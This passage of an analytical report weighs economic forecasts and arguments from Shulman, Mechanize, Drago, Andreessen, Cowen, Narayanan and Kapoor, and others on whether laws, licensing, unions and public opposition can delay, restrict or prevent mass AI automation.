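# How far regulation and social resistance can limit the mass deployment of AI automation

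## The question and the size of the gains at stake

AI automation is the use of AI systems or robots to do paid work in place of people, rather than to help people do it. Economists, AI researchers and policy analysts disagree about how far laws, professions, unions and public opposition could hold it back once the machines are good enough. The dispute is over whether it more closely resembles nuclear power or steam-driven industry. Many countries turned away from nuclear power even though it worked. Steam-driven industry spread from Britain to its rivals despite a British ban on exporting machinery, and none of the early industrial powers managed to keep it to itself.

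How far regulation and social resistance can limit AI automation depends largely on how much the automation is worth. A country could give up a 1% gain in income with little noticeable effect, but it would be much harder to give up growth that doubled its income every three years. Researchers have published estimates close to each of these figures.

### Deployment and resistance

Mass deployment means the use of AI automation across most of the economy, which usually comes long after the invention or the first successful trial. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), distinguishes what AI can technically do from what it can do cost-effectively. A firm first pays to fit the system into its own software and routines. This cost is often large and hard for outsiders to measure. The firm then pays for computing every time the system runs. If the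 two costs together exceed the savings, the firm won't use the system, even if it is capable of the work. An adoption survey would count that firm as a non-user, just as it would if resistance had stopped the firm from using AI.

Regulatory resistance consists of laws, licences, liability rules and permits that forbid automation, delay it or raise its cost. Social resistance is opposition by other means, such as strikes, boycotts, sabotage, professional norms and refusal by customers. The two often go together, since a strike may lead to a statute. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule quickly, but it can't legislate away public distaste for robot nurses. That distaste stops only the people who feel it, while a law also stops firms and customers who would willingly use automation.

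Resistance can delay deployment, reserve some of the work for people, or prohibit automation. Suppose an AI system could do all of a notary's job. If approval takes eight years, that is delay. If the law lets the system draft a deed but requires a human notary to sign it, signing is reserved work, meaning a task that stays with people by law or contract however good the machines become. If the law invalidates any deed prepared by a machine, that is prohibition.

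Much of the argument over AI fails to distinguish prohibition from delay and partial restriction. People who say that resistance will fail tend to mean that no coalition can prohibit so valuable a technology everywhere and permanently. People who say that resistance is already working tend to point to delays and to tasks reserved for humans. Both can be right, and resistance that fails to achieve prohibition can still matter in practice, since a thirty-year delay is as good as a prohibition for most people now working.

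### How large the gains could be

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. This range comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it.

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting, which implies that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks, weighted by wages. Acemoglu assumes that it can do 23% of those at a profit, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with generative AI suggested labour savings of 27%, which is 14.4% of total costs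 once other inputs are included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, the most that AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). With the investment that would follow, GDP would be 0.9% to 1.6% higher. Acemoglu then lowers the productivity figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and much of the remaining work is harder.

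This calculation is transparent, but its inputs are old. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments published in 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years, and that assumption has held up worst. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research. It cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, though a mathematical result does not by itself raise GDP.

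Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as about 0.55% over a decade, with some 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. In the same interview, Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly all the mental work that people do). He does not deny that such a system would be worth a great deal, but he doubts that one is close.

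*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, points out that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a much larger gain from Acemoglu's formula by using different inputs. They estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which compounds to between 5% and 14% over a decade. Goldman Sachs, in a 2023 forecast that Acemoglu quotes, expected AI to raise world GDP by 7%. Another forecast based on current AI, from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, is lower, at 1.5% of GDP by 2035. All these forecasters assume AI will take over or speed up a limited part of today's work, with people doing the rest.

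The highest estimates are of explosive growth, in which world output grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes the case from history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended around 1880 because richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI that could stand in for people would restore the loop, since an economy can turn output into more AI systems much faster than into more adults. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

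In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. In their main model, output is Y = A·K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (AI workers included) and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. Human labour is not in the equation because AI does the work. The model uses the ratio λ/φ, which is about 0.32 in US data, to account for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1, so β has to be above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by a little over 60%.

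They also reach 30% growth without any technical progress. If an AI system that does one average worker's job costs about $15,000 in computing, a society that saves a fifth of its income can add such systems fast enough to grow at that rate. The $15,000 figure is less reliable than the algebra because it rests on a rough guess at how much computation a human brain performs, and assumes software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

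The high estimates depend on AI being able to replace people in most or all tasks. Economists disagree about what happens if it falls somewhat short. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that improve slowly to hold back the rest, while newer work by Davidson and colleagues finds that growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A law that reserves a task for people can create a bottleneck even where AI could do the task.

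Economists between these camps accept most of the predicted AI capabilities but doubt the predicted growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have growth reaching 15% a year by 2030 only in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

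The most useful evidence on why informed people differ comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On that premise, which is close to Davidson's, the economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The researchers told respondents that the scenario described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into firms could delay its use. Most of the disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from beliefs about the pace of AI progress. It isn't possible to tell how much of the 3.5% forecast reflects expected resistance and how much reflects ordinary economic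 limits, although that split is central to this report's question.

Such numbers can mislead when used to predict whether resistance will win, because they may already include its effects. Shenk attributes the OECD's low forecast, about half a percentage point a year, largely to the regulation, licensing, liability and inertia that its economists expect. Anyone who cites that figure to show that the gains are too small to overcome resistance is counting the resistance twice. The incentive to deploy AI depends on how much it would add if people allowed it.

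How much a country loses by delaying AI automation depends on which estimate is right. If Acemoglu is right, a country that holds it back for ten years gives up between 1% and 2% of its GDP. If AI automation could raise growth to 30% a year, a country that stays at 3% for ten years ends up with an economy about a tenth of the size it could have had.

### The economy in late 2026

AI agents are now very capable, and many people use them. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every several months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found adoption widespread but shallow, and measured gains smaller than those the executives perceived. Carollo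 and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026.

Construction is the part of the AI boom that shows up clearly in the national accounts. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the figure to 0.6%. These estimates measure the effect of spending on AI, and would be much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman describes the signs that using AI has raised productivity as "debatable and not large".

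The latest productivity figures don't settle how large the gains from AI will be. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But the preliminary estimate was 3.6%, and growth over the full year was 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. A San Francisco Fed measure that strips out the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder rose just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, though that was before the strong third quarter.

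Acemoglu would predict small effects at this stage. People who expect explosive growth should expect them too, since measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies lagged investment by years. Effects would also be small if resistance were already slowing deployment. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from particular industries and from earlier technologies, because national totals fit all three. All the very high estimates depend on AI replacing people in most tasks, and the totals do show that this has not yet happened in the US economy. No government has so far had to choose between keeping its restrictions and gaining the growth those estimates describe.

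## The view that the gains are too large to refuse

Some researchers are confident that most governments would drop their restrictions if keeping them meant giving up explosive growth. They argue that no country will keep refusing a technology that could multiply its income many times over. In their view, people expect resistance to succeed mainly because they remember technologies, such as nuclear power, that countries could refuse without losing much.

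Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this case in a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Erdil and Besiroglu make it more cautiously in their growth paper's discussion of regulation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go furthest in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that full automation of the economy is inevitable. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells services for automating work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because Erdil and Besiroglu co-wrote two of them and thanked Shulman for his comments on their growth paper.

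### The argument step by step

None of the three sets out the whole argument in order, but together they supply these steps:

1. AI that could do nearly all paid work would raise a country's output at least tenfold.
2. The technologies that governments have held back, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, offered far smaller gains, and other technologies could do nearly the same job.
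3. What happened to those technologies is therefore a poor guide to what governments would do about AI automation.
4. At least one country would allow AI automation in order to get rich, and it could get most of the gains without waiting for the rest of the world.
5. Other countries would follow, because their citizens would want the same incomes and their governments would fear falling behind militarily.
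6. Only a lasting agreement among the great powers could prevent this, and they would find it harder to enforce as AI became cheaper to build.
7. Laws and opposition may therefore delay AI automation, but they probably won't prevent it.

The comparison with nuclear power comes mostly from Shulman. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had objected that rich countries restrict even ordinary building and that the whole world struggles to finish a dozen or so nuclear plants a year, so a hundredfold increase in construction was hard to believe. Shulman answered that nuclear power could have made electricity somewhat cheaper and prevented many deaths from air pollution, but would not have transformed a national economy. A single permissive country also couldn't supply everyone else. France, for example, generates much of its electricity cheaply from reactors but can't ship it around the world. And no country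 lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. He thinks much the same is true of genetically modified crops.

The AI Shulman has in mind would do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, for less than a cent an hour in electricity. A country that banned it might give up incomes of $1 million to $10 million per person. With gains that large, he expects a regulatory haven to appear, a place that attracts business by allowing what others forbid. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses a favourable environment. He thinks it would allow the AI if doing so could multiply its income by a hundred. The haven's robots could then build more robots and computers, first at home, then in countries that trade with it, and eventually at sea and in space.

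This view depends on AI being as capable and cheap as Shulman assumes. If Acemoglu's low estimate is right, the argument fails at its first step. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulators may face fewer obstacles if AI turns out to be worth less than growth models predict.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that, as a general rule, a technology is easy to restrain when it has a close substitute, meaning one that does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. People without nuclear power can heat their homes with gas or coal. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. Human cloning has no close substitute, yet nobody has developed it, and they concede that it looks like "a genuine counterexample". They explain this exception by arguing that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country any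 competitive advantage. With that amendment, the rule is that a technology is hard to refuse if it has no close substitute and would bring huge benefits soon.

How the rule applies to AI is less clear than they suggest. The person who now does a job is usually a close substitute for AI, at least at first. A country could keep its human notaries and lose almost nothing, but if it kept people in every job it would lose whatever growth AI could bring. Legislatures mostly regulate one occupation at a time, though, and each time the cost of keeping people is small. So the rule implies that governments could easily pass many separate restrictions, even if the total cost became enormous. This would get harder as AI got cheaper, because a worker who costs a hundred times as much as a machine is no longer a close substitute for it.

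### Enforcing a ban as AI gets cheaper

Erdil and Besiroglu take the case for regulation more seriously than the Mechanize essay does. They point out that AI now looks easier to regulate than it did a decade earlier, because training a leading system takes vast amounts of data and computing hardware, and governments can find large data centres. They think governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 calculations for some time. Courts could also interpret copyright law in a way that cuts off training data, and legislatures could require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals.

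They doubt that such limits would last, mainly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with less computation. They cite two estimates from computer vision of how long training methods take to double in efficiency, 9 months and 16 months. Over ten years, the slower rate would cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 180, and the faster rate by about 10,000, for example from 10^27 calculations to 10^23. The price of a given amount of computing also halves about every two and a half years. In principle, the resources needed for training could keep falling for a long time, since a human brain learns using far less energy and data than today's AI does. If training an AI system took no more resources than raising a child, enforcing a ban would require surveillance on the scale of tracking every child born.

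Cheaper training undermines a ban on building AI much more than a ban on using it. Hospitals, banks, law firms and haulage companies have addresses, and licences they could lose. If the law says that a doctor must examine each patient, a hospital can't get round it just because someone abroad has trained a medical AI on a single computer. Cheaper training does make it more profitable to break or repeal the rule. But most laws that reserve work for people apply where the work happens, and inspectors can enforce them without knowing anything about training runs.

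### What the authors concede

All three sources accept that resistance could slow AI automation. Barnett and colleagues write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and the only option they rule out is giving up the technology altogether. Shulman thinks the great powers could bring about "a significant slowdown" if they found a way to stop fearing each other's military gains. They would have reasons to try, since very fast growth could upset the balance of power or make biological weapons easier to build, and no state wants to lose control of its AI. He suggests that even people who favour growth might settle for an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. Even that slower pace would be 100% annual growth, over three times the threshold for explosive growth.

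Shulman gives no probability of his own for a regulatory slowdown, though he says he would be happy to argue about whether it is 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%. He calls it "naive" to infer from wealthy cities blocking new housing that states would forgo something like the Industrial Revolution packed into a few years.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, which an appendix to their paper defines as a probability of 10% to 33%. They later called full automation inevitable, a much stronger claim. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary from their institute, Epoch AI, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, alongside slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what their users intend.

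The 10% to 33% range estimates the chance that resistance prevents explosive growth, not the chance that it prevents mass deployment. By the paper's definition, a world growing at 15% a year would not have explosive growth, though AI might be doing most of the work. A country that banned AI automation for twenty years and then allowed it could still see explosive growth before the end of the century. To prevent explosive growth, regulation would have to keep growth near its historical rate for several decades.

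In their list of open questions, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they don't know how a technology's value affects the strength of the regulation against it, or whether governments have often blocked for decades innovations that could have raised GDP tenfold. The claim that AI is too valuable to refuse depends on the answers. They call the historical record sparse because so few technologies of that value have existed, and the nearest they can find are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Their main evidence is Britain's failure to stop the export of its machinery. But Britain was using the machines itself and trying to keep them from its rivals, so its failure is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself but weak evidence on whether it can refuse one at home.

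### Some countries or most of them

The argument best supports the claim that at least one country will deploy AI automation on a large scale, because a worldwide ban would fail if even one capable government refused to take part. It is harder to show that most countries would deploy it.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI policy will look more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear power. Shulman draws a similar comparison, noting that the great powers, and countries without a nuclear-armed protector, sought nuclear weapons. Yet fewer than ten countries have them today, and the others rely on allies or do without. If AI automation followed the same pattern, a few powerful states would have it and most of the world would not.

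The argument for AI automation spreading from a few countries to most is that it would make its users rich, which nuclear weapons don't. Shulman agrees with Wiblin that voters who saw incomes multiply in the Emirates would want the same. Housing is a precedent against this. Shulman himself observes that Dubai and Chinese cities go up very quickly, while restrictions in New York and San Francisco have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. Decades of rapid building elsewhere have not persuaded people in those two cities to copy it. Shulman could reply that a hundredfold rise in income would be far more persuasive than cheaper flats, and he may well be right, but no voters have yet faced that choice.

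A haven might also have less access to AI technology than Shulman expects. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, US nuclear regulation applied only in the United States but seems to have held back nuclear research around the world. Something similar could happen with AI if the countries that restricted it also developed it. The Emirates could offer permissive rules and cheap land, but they would still need advanced chips, and the United States and its partners already restrict their export.

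Shulman also says that if growth were as fast as he expects, a normal election cycle would be like holding one election for the whole Industrial Revolution, with a British prime minister chosen in 1800 still in office today. This could help either side, because legislatures that slow would struggle both to pass new bans in time and to repeal existing licensing and liability laws, which restrict automation by default. Shulman expects cheap AI lawyers and advisers to help firms and governments through the paperwork, but unions and professional bodies could use them too.

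### Use and reserved work

Much of the evidence in the Mechanize essay concerns invention. Barnett and colleagues cite discoveries that different people made independently at about the same time. Inventors in France and the United States each found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Even if they are right, people may not use those technologies widely. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month, Drago gives the example of the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them to move goods. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts.

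The essay predicts that machines will eventually do virtually every job. This is a prediction about how the technology will be used, and the essay concedes that regulating use may work. It gives a good reason to expect firms to want full automation but doesn't show that governments would allow it in every occupation.

Shulman expects that if the law reserved certain decisions for people, those people would "rubber stamp" whatever their AI advisers recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents that their staff have written. Where such a restriction did hurt productivity, he expects that the same pressures that brought AI into the rest of the economy would push governments to lift it.

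This argument is convincing for rules that require only a signature. A human notary could approve a thousand AI-drafted deeds in a day, so the requirement would give the notary an income but barely slow the economy. Rules that require a person's time or presence are harder to reduce to a formality. If the law requires a driver in the cab of each lorry, or one nurse for every four patients on a ward, the employer has to hire that many people however good the machines are. A haven abroad can't get round such rules either, because although it can sell drug designs or software to the rest of the world, it needs Ohio's permission to nurse a patient there.

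Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much growth would remain if some work were reserved for people. In one version of their model, people keep a tenth of all tasks, machines do the rest almost without limit, and output still rises a hundredfold. If people keep a quarter of tasks and those tasks are harder to do without, output rises about eightfold, which could rule out explosive growth if the rise were slow. They conclude that large pockets of human work are a weak objection to explosive growth. So even if they are right about growth, laws could still reserve a tenth or more of today's tasks for people.

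### Whether nuclear power misleads people

Part of the argument is that people expect resistance to win because the examples they know involve technologies of modest value. Shulman says that people who follow the battles over housing in rich cities have such losses at the front of their minds. He and Wiblin explain economists' doubts about AI in a similar way. They suggest that economists have spent so long telling students and the public that machines don't cause mass unemployment that they now react against the idea of a machine that can do every job.

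Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Shulman infers people's reasoning from the examples they give when they argue, and cites no survey or experiment on how they form their expectations. Someone might mention nuclear power because it is familiar, while relying on what they have seen of their own profession's licensing board, or on a belief that AI is worth less than Shulman thinks. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe the same technology to different groups, vary only how much it would add to national income, and ask how likely governments are to ban it. If people gave the same answer for a 1% gain and a hundredfold gain, Shulman would have a good case that they ignore the size of the gain.

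People who expect AI automation to spread despite resistance may be relying on a skewed set of examples, because steam engines and printing presses are much better known than inventions that were stopped early. They might still be right about AI for other reasons.

### Drago's reply

Drago's main objection to the Mechanize essay is moral. He calls its outlook "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. He thinks calling full automation inevitable lets its builders avoid blame for a choice they are making. Mechanize needs scarce engineers, so it has a motive to tell them that turning the job down would change nothing. Drago argues that if the outcome were certain, nobody would have to work to bring it about. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that act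 for individual people and are meant to keep them economically relevant.

A forecast can be correct even if the forecaster profits from it, though whether it excuses anyone is a separate question. People can also consistently work toward something they consider inevitable, because they may want it sooner or want a share of the proceeds. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they can choose whether to hasten automation. They favor doing so because it would bring medical cures and great abundance, a reason separate from its inevitability.

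In *Water Above the Ocean*, another critic complains that their essay gives very little support for that reason. The critic, a self-described technological determinist, agrees that economic pressure largely sets a society's direction but thinks the speed and route still matter a great deal. For example, the United States, Canada and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but they left in very different ways, with hundreds of thousands of deaths in India. The critic also expects the Teamsters, an American union that represents many drivers, to fight self-driving cars in vain, and thinks the main result will be that people die in road accidents during the delay.

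Drago's charge that the inevitability thesis is unfalsifiable matters more for predicting whether resistance will work. If countries hold a technology back, supporters of the thesis can always say that the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The Mechanize essay comes close to this argument in its treatment of cloning. Supporters could make the thesis testable by measuring a technology's value separately from its adoption, for example by the savings it brings where it is legal, and by saying beforehand how long resistance would have to last to count as a success. Barnett and colleagues do neither, although their rule allows both.

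Drago also thinks that AI that helps people work, instead of replacing them, might be a close substitute for full automation. He compares it to renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. If he were right, the rule in the Mechanize essay would imply that countries could give up full automation without losing much. The essay's example of cleaning rooms is a strong reply. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. The number of workers limits how much assisted workers can produce, and explosive growth requires removing that limit. Drago's case also relied partly on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. AI that assists people may be a close substitute if the gains from automation are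 modest, but probably not if they are as large as Shulman expects.

Another difficulty is who receives the gains. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. A country could become a hundred times richer while most of its voters lost their wages, and those voters might well reject automation even if the country as a whole would be foolish to refuse it. Shulman's solution is redistribution. Some governments already spend about half of GDP, and if they kept spending that share after output rose a hundredfold, people without wages would be far richer than they are now. He adds that this requires citizens to keep some political influence, or those in charge to be willing to share. Voters would also have to trust the promise of redistribution, because they would be deciding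 about automation before most of the money existed.

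## The views that institutions will slow automation or that societies can refuse it

Two groups of writers reject the idea that AI is too valuable to hold back. One group thinks AI automation will take decades to spread because laws and organisations change slowly, whatever anyone wants. The other thinks a society could decide against AI automation, or against building AI able to do most jobs, and keep to that decision. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to take decades but doubt that governments could keep powerful AI from spreading if they tried.

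### Regulated sectors

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in March 2023 that AI can't raise overall unemployment because the law keeps it out of most jobs. "AI is simply already illegal across most of the economy", he wrote (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen*). He thinks the rules all but forbid new technology in education, health care, housing and anything the government provides or controls, so prices there climb. Firms that sell software, phone service or televisions can use whatever technology they like, so their quality rises and their prices fall. As a result, spending shifts toward the regulated sectors, which he expects to end up as 99% of the economy.

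If people keep buying similar amounts of everything, the share of spending that goes to regulated goods rises as other goods get cheaper. Suppose a regulated and an unregulated sector each start with half of all spending, and prices in the unregulated sector fall 5% a year relative to prices in the regulated one. After 20 years, the regulated sector takes about 74% of spending, even though people buy no more of what it sells. The shift would be smaller if people bought a lot more of the cheap goods, or used them to replace the expensive ones, for example by learning from an AI tutor instead of paying for a degree.

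Andreessen's main evidence is a chart of inflation-adjusted price changes in about a dozen sectors, which Wood From Eden's *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen* reproduces. The chart can't show that law caused the difference. Work that depends on people's time gets more expensive in any growing economy, because employers have to match the wages that staff could earn in industries where productivity is rising. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it would make childcare more expensive even in a country that didn't regulate it. "Illegal" is also too strong. Licensing reserves the practice of medicine for doctors, but a doctor can still use a chatbot, which leaves room for a lot of automation in work that the doctor signs off.

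Andreessen used this argument in 2023 to reassure people about their jobs, but by January 2024, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he was worried that doctor licensing and teachers' unions would "basically outlaw" AI in health and education. Burleigh (2025), in *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*, quotes him as still saying that many licensed, unionised or civil-service workers "literally cannot be replaced", even though he considers ChatGPT a better doctor than most people's own. In *Marc Andreessen* (2026), a podcast interview, he again rejected the idea that AI simply sweeps the world, but he put more weight on 50 years of slow productivity growth and on shrinking populations, which he expects to leave employers short of workers. He invests in technology companies that would gain from looser rules, so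 he has a motive to blame regulation.

Dourado's 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* goes through the largest industries one at a time. Housing costs in big cities depend mostly on permission to use land, and he sees no way for AI to change local politics. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline, power line or mine in the United States faces years of permits, protests and lawsuits. In transport, the Biden administration had opposed letting cargo trains run with one fewer crew member, and supersonic flight over the country had been illegal for 50 years. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Media, where nobody needs a permit, was the only industry Dourado felt sure AI would disrupt. But media is perhaps 2% of world GDP, so doubling the value of its output would add only about 2% to world output.

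Dourado blames the law less than Andreessen does. Estate agents were still taking nearly 6% of the price of most American homes in 2023, and he blames a cartel that survived the internet. He attributes most of the rise in clinical trial costs to dysfunction within the drug industry. He doubts construction robots because of their cost. Better AI could remove that obstacle without any change in the law, since a cheap robot that could frame a house would lower costs wherever people may already build.

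### Slow organisations

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks human habits matter at least as much as law. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he agrees with Andreessen that slow sectors take a growing share of the economy, but he attributes this to the cost disease and to institutions that are bad at change, such as faculty senates. His main legal example is drug approval. If AI finds good drug candidates ten times as fast but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them at the old rate, patients get few extra drugs. Slow adopters, staff who hate AI and energy shortages can have the same effect without any law. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes a similar list from him, in which regulation is one of five items.

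Cowen also borrows the O-ring model, in which the weakest contributor sets the quality of the whole. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a person gets one of them right 90% of the time, the job can't succeed more than 90% of the time, however good the AI doing the other nine is. Cowen expects people to be the weakest contributors soon. But a firm would then have a strong reason to remove the person from the process, so his argument holds only if something prevents that. The law often does in hospitals and courtrooms, but in an ordinary office the obstacle may be habit or mistrust, which can give competitors that automate an advantage.

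Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, which he says would make the world very different after a few decades. The effect on income is fairly small, though, since GDP would be 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty than with steady 2% growth. He cites electricity, which arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and North American growth, which has stayed close to 2% through wars and a depression. He admits he can't explain why growth has been so smooth. That growth record is a weak guide to machines that replace workers, because people were doing the work for that whole period.

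New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that in his May 2026 keynote Cowen still expected human bottlenecks to limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. He kept this estimate even though AI had improved a great deal in the 15 months between the essay and the talk. That is consistent with his reasoning, because he says none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI can do.

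Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed theory of delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their theory as four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. The early stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so laboratory progress can't get far ahead of use. Much of what an AI system would need to know about a job is unwritten, and some of it can be learned only through experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies won't allow at unlimited speed.

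Some of their evidence is already old. They noted that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also described its effect on real software engineering as modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. That does not necessarily undermine the theory, which concerns what happens after a capability exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers against adopting their view merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them.

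Law is a minor part of this theory. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed regulation as one of three limits on AI's economic impact, alongside building products and changing how organisations work, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, found similar obstacles in the legal profession. One is the rules against practising law without a licence. The others, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), are adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight. Repealing the licensing rules would not stop both sides in a lawsuit from using AI to overwhelm each other with documents.

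Their forecast is also partly a recommendation because, as Second Thoughts points out, the essay includes choices they think society should make, such as keeping people in charge of AI systems. They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to help. If AI became reliable enough to need little supervision, only law or custom, and not the market, would still favour keeping people in charge.

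Narayanan still defended the theory in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). In his July keynote he said it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because a defender could call any fast change a discontinuity.

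### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks checking AI's work will use up much of the time it saves. He calls this the "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026). A spreadsheet may contain bad figures, but its arithmetic is reliable, whereas AI can produce a convincing legal brief with made-up cases in it, so somebody who knows the law has to read it. In one large study of customer support, where answers are standard and easy to judge, AI raised productivity by about 14%. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI made them about 19% slower, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting.

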